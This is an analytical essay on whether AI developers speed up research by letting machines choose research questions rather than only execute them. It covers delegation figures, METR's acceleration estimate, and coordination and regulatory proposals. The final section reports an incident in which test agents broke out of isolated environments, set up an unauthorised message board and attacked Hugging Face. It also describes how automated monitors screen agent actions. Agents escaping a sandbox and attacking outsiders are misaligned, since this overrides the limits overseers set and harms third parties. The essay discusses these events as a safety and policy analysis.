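If people keep the choice of question, machines may have to wait for them to make it. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, of which 10 go on choosing its goals. A machine that does the other 90 hours of work twenty times faster needs 4.5 hours, so the whole project takes 14.5 hours. That makes it 6.9 times faster than before, not 20 times. In general,

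speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

where h is the share of the original time that people still spend choosing goals, and k is how many times faster the machine does the rest. With h at 10%, even an infinitely fast machine gives a speed-up of only ten, which is the kind of limit Gwern's argument for agents relies on. If the machine also chose the goals, again twenty times faster, the project would take 5 hours.

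### One person, many runs

Suppose a person spends 10 hours reading about a field and comes away with 20 questions. Working alone at 90 hours per question, the person would need 10 + 20 × 90 = 1,810 hours in total. If a machine answers the questions one after another at 4.5 hours each, the total is 10 + 20 × 4.5 = 100 hours. That is 18.1 times faster, which recovers most of the speedup lost by having a person choose the questions.

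The person can also supply questions to several machines working in parallel. Nine machines get through 20 questions in about 10 hours, which is how long the person needs to prepare the next 20, so no machine has to wait after the first session.

Waiting for a person to choose the next question again slows research considerably when runs are short, especially if each question depends on the last answer, because the person then can't prepare a list. The table is based on assumed times of half an hour for a person to choose a question and a minute and a half for a machine.

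| Length of each run | Parallel runs one person can supply | 20 dependent runs, person choosing | 20 dependent runs, machine choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 180 | 1,810 hours | 1,800.5 hours |
| 4.5 hours | 9 | 100 hours | 90.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 20 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 6 minutes | Less than 1 | 12 hours | 2.5 hours |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work took 88 hours, so spending half an hour choosing the question would have added less than 1%. When each run takes six minutes, waiting for a person makes the work take almost five times as long. The table also omits delays when nobody is available. For example, a machine that finishes on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

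But a six-minute experiment rarely answers a whole research question. It usually serves a subgoal, and people can let the machine choose subgoals while they choose the question, which might change once a month. The delay in waiting for a person to decide is therefore a strong reason to delegate subgoals but a weak reason to delegate questions, except in fields where machines can answer whole questions in minutes.

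Other parts of a researcher's job limit the speed-up in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

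### Checking takes time whoever chose the question

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of that time checking its output. Spending little time on checking isn't necessarily a good sign, since it can also mean that a scientist trusts the output too much. The survey also found that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research as AI makes the earlier ones easier.

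People still have to spend time checking results when a machine chooses the question. Suppose checking each result takes 24 hours, about what Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated for the output of their swarms. The project in the example then takes 38.5 hours if a person chooses the goals and 29 hours if the machine does. That makes the project 1.3 times as fast with machine-chosen goals, compared with 2.9 times as fast if nobody checks anything. Letting the machine choose may also add to the checking, because someone has to decide whether its question was worth asking.

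Parallel runs make the backlog worse. If nine machines together produce 20 results every 10 hours, and each result takes 24 hours to check, every batch needs 480 hours of checking, enough to occupy 48 people. A laboratory in that position gains little by choosing questions faster and might do better to choose them more slowly. Spending an extra half-hour on each question saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one pointless review in 48.

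Automatic checks such as Lean reduce the human effort where they exist. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a theoretical analysis according to which the human effort a project needs depends on how much of it is new, even with very capable agents. If so, agents would save less human time on open-ended research than on routine research, because more of the work is new.

### What "AI-led" means at Anthropic

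AI developers have started to publish figures on how much of their own research they delegate to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out measures of how much AI contributes, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

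Anthropic rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Led" means AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. None of it was fully autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

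By this definition, a person starts each AI-led task. But a high-level prompt could contain a precise question or only a scope, and the 26% does not distinguish between them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. In some of the 26%, AI may therefore have chosen the direction as well as subgoals. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own models. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, and a separate copy of Claude rated the tasks.

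Customers seem to divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so knowing what to ask for still mattered.

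### How much faster Anthropic is moving

To measure what this delegation has achieved, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

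Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate has doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

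Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Anthropic thus appears to have sped up greatly while people still supervised all the measured work. This suggests that a developer can gain a lot without letting machines choose its questions, though it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic would have moved by doing so. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already chosen the question and the test for success. Machines could be improving more slowly or more quickly at choosing questions.

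### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target date for an automated AI researcher, which would also work under human supervision, is March 2028.

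By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company sorted its agents' writing by type of work, from deciding what to work on to reporting the findings. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. The amount of text is a crude guide to influence, because an agent can change the course of a project in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of routine code. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

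People also have to help after the agents start. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The calculation of 14.5 hours assumes that the agent finishes without help. If agents need help with assigned tasks, letting them choose the tasks would not remove that need.

### Would a competitor gain by delegating questions?

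Execution took 90 of the 100 hours in the example, and a developer can delegate that work while a person still chooses the question. How much a rival could gain by also letting its machine choose the questions depends on how good those questions are. With dependent runs of 4.5 hours, letting the machine choose cuts the total from 100 hours to 90.5. The rival then breaks even if the machine's questions lead to important results 90.5% as often as a person's.

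With six-minute runs, the figure falls to 21%, so the rival could ask much worse questions and still pull ahead. But if someone has to spend 24 hours checking each result before the next run, the figure rises to 98%, because choosing the question then takes little of the total time.

The pressure to delegate the choice of questions should therefore be greatest where experiments are short, each depends on the last, and a program can score the results. Small experiments in AI research often fit that description, while training a large model or testing a drug does not. Developers may feel the pressure most in their own work, where discoveries also help them build the AI systems that make later discoveries.

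A restricted developer could narrow the gap by having a machine propose several questions and a person pick one. If each choice takes the machine a minute and a half and the person another three minutes, twenty dependent six-minute runs would take 3.5 hours, compared with 12 hours when the person does all the choosing. The rival would then break even if its questions were 71% as good. With only three minutes, though, a person may approve whatever the machine ranks first.

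Anthropic argues that it would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste, because most of the gain comes from delegating execution. People would spend most of their time on the small share of the work that sets its direction, and each would steer much more research than before.

Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to choose the next direction or subgoal within an existing project. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the same improvement extends to choosing the projects themselves, competing developers will have more reason to delegate that choice, because it will save them time with less loss of quality than now.

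### Do organisations set the pace?

A small saving in time may not matter if results then wait for months before anyone uses them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. This could weaken the incentive to let machines choose research questions. If a rival of the battery group saved 10 hours that way, carmakers would still have to test the electrolyte, redesign their batteries and find suppliers, so the rival would reach customers at almost the same time.

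The argument is weaker for an AI developer, which can use a discovery in its own next model without waiting for the rest of the economy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Mowshowitz writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor.

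Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Choosing a research question is an open-ended task, so by their account a developer could automate much of its research and still have good reason to leave that choice to people.

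### Attempts to change the incentive

A developer that expects to fall behind if it restricts its machines might still restrict them if its competitors did the same. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later Anthropic published measures meant partly to let outsiders see how fast each company is moving. Without measures like these, a company can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to an agreement.

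OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss figures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

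Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns during later reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A limit on loss also wouldn't determine who chooses the research questions. Two companies could stay within the same limit while only one let its models choose.

Restricting certain systems may slow a developer less than it seems. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the decline. Similarly, a developer that stopped its systems from choosing their own questions could keep its computers busy by assigning them more questions. Being able to shift work in this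 way also makes a slowdown harder to achieve.

Governments could apply one rule to every competitor. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

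This would change the incentive only if the countries with the leading developers joined and could detect violations. "Control" also needs a definition, because machines could still choose their own questions under a rule that a person must be able to stop them, but not under a rule that people must set the direction of research. So far Burnham has proposed principles and put them ahead of a dedicated British law.

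An agreement among companies also faces a legal obstacle. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

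The case shows that companies may be sued for agreeing to voluntary restrictions, even though a company that holds back alone may lose customers. The suit concerns the pace of development. A shared rule about who chooses research questions might be easier to defend because it wouldn't have to reduce output. But competitors would still be agreeing on how to make their products, so they might want legal guidance first.

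### Can assigned goals prevent harm?

One reason for companies to accept such limits is that self-chosen goals may be more dangerous than assigned ones. More autonomous agents may develop behaviour that their creators did not intend and that people find harder to monitor. In AI research, a machine that chose the questions could also steer the design of its successors. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because progress in making AI follow human intentions may not keep up with its other abilities. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely, which is an argument for leaving important choices to people in the meantime.

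An agent can also do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents got onto the internet through a service they could reach from their isolated test environments. They turned the service into an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. People had set the tests, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

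The harm here came from the subgoals, and it happened even though OpenAI had assigned the question. This supports restrictions on the means an agent may use, such as those in Microsoft's draft code, whether or not people choose its questions. It also supports Bengio's reason for wanting a Scientist AI that has no goals in the world. Requiring people to choose an agent's goals also would not stop them from deliberately assigning harmful ones.

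Still, an assigned question gives supervisors a standard for judging an agent's behaviour. Attacking a live company was plainly not part of the internal test. If an agent were free to choose its own security research, it could describe the same attack as a project it had chosen, and its supervisors would need another reason to object. Letting agents choose their own questions therefore adds to the risk from subgoals, but nobody has measured by how much.

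Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent such incidents, because responding to them can use up the time an agent saves by ignoring restrictions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

Developers now run too many agents for people to monitor every subgoal by hand. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. One automatic system screened each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examined roughly the 50 most serious.
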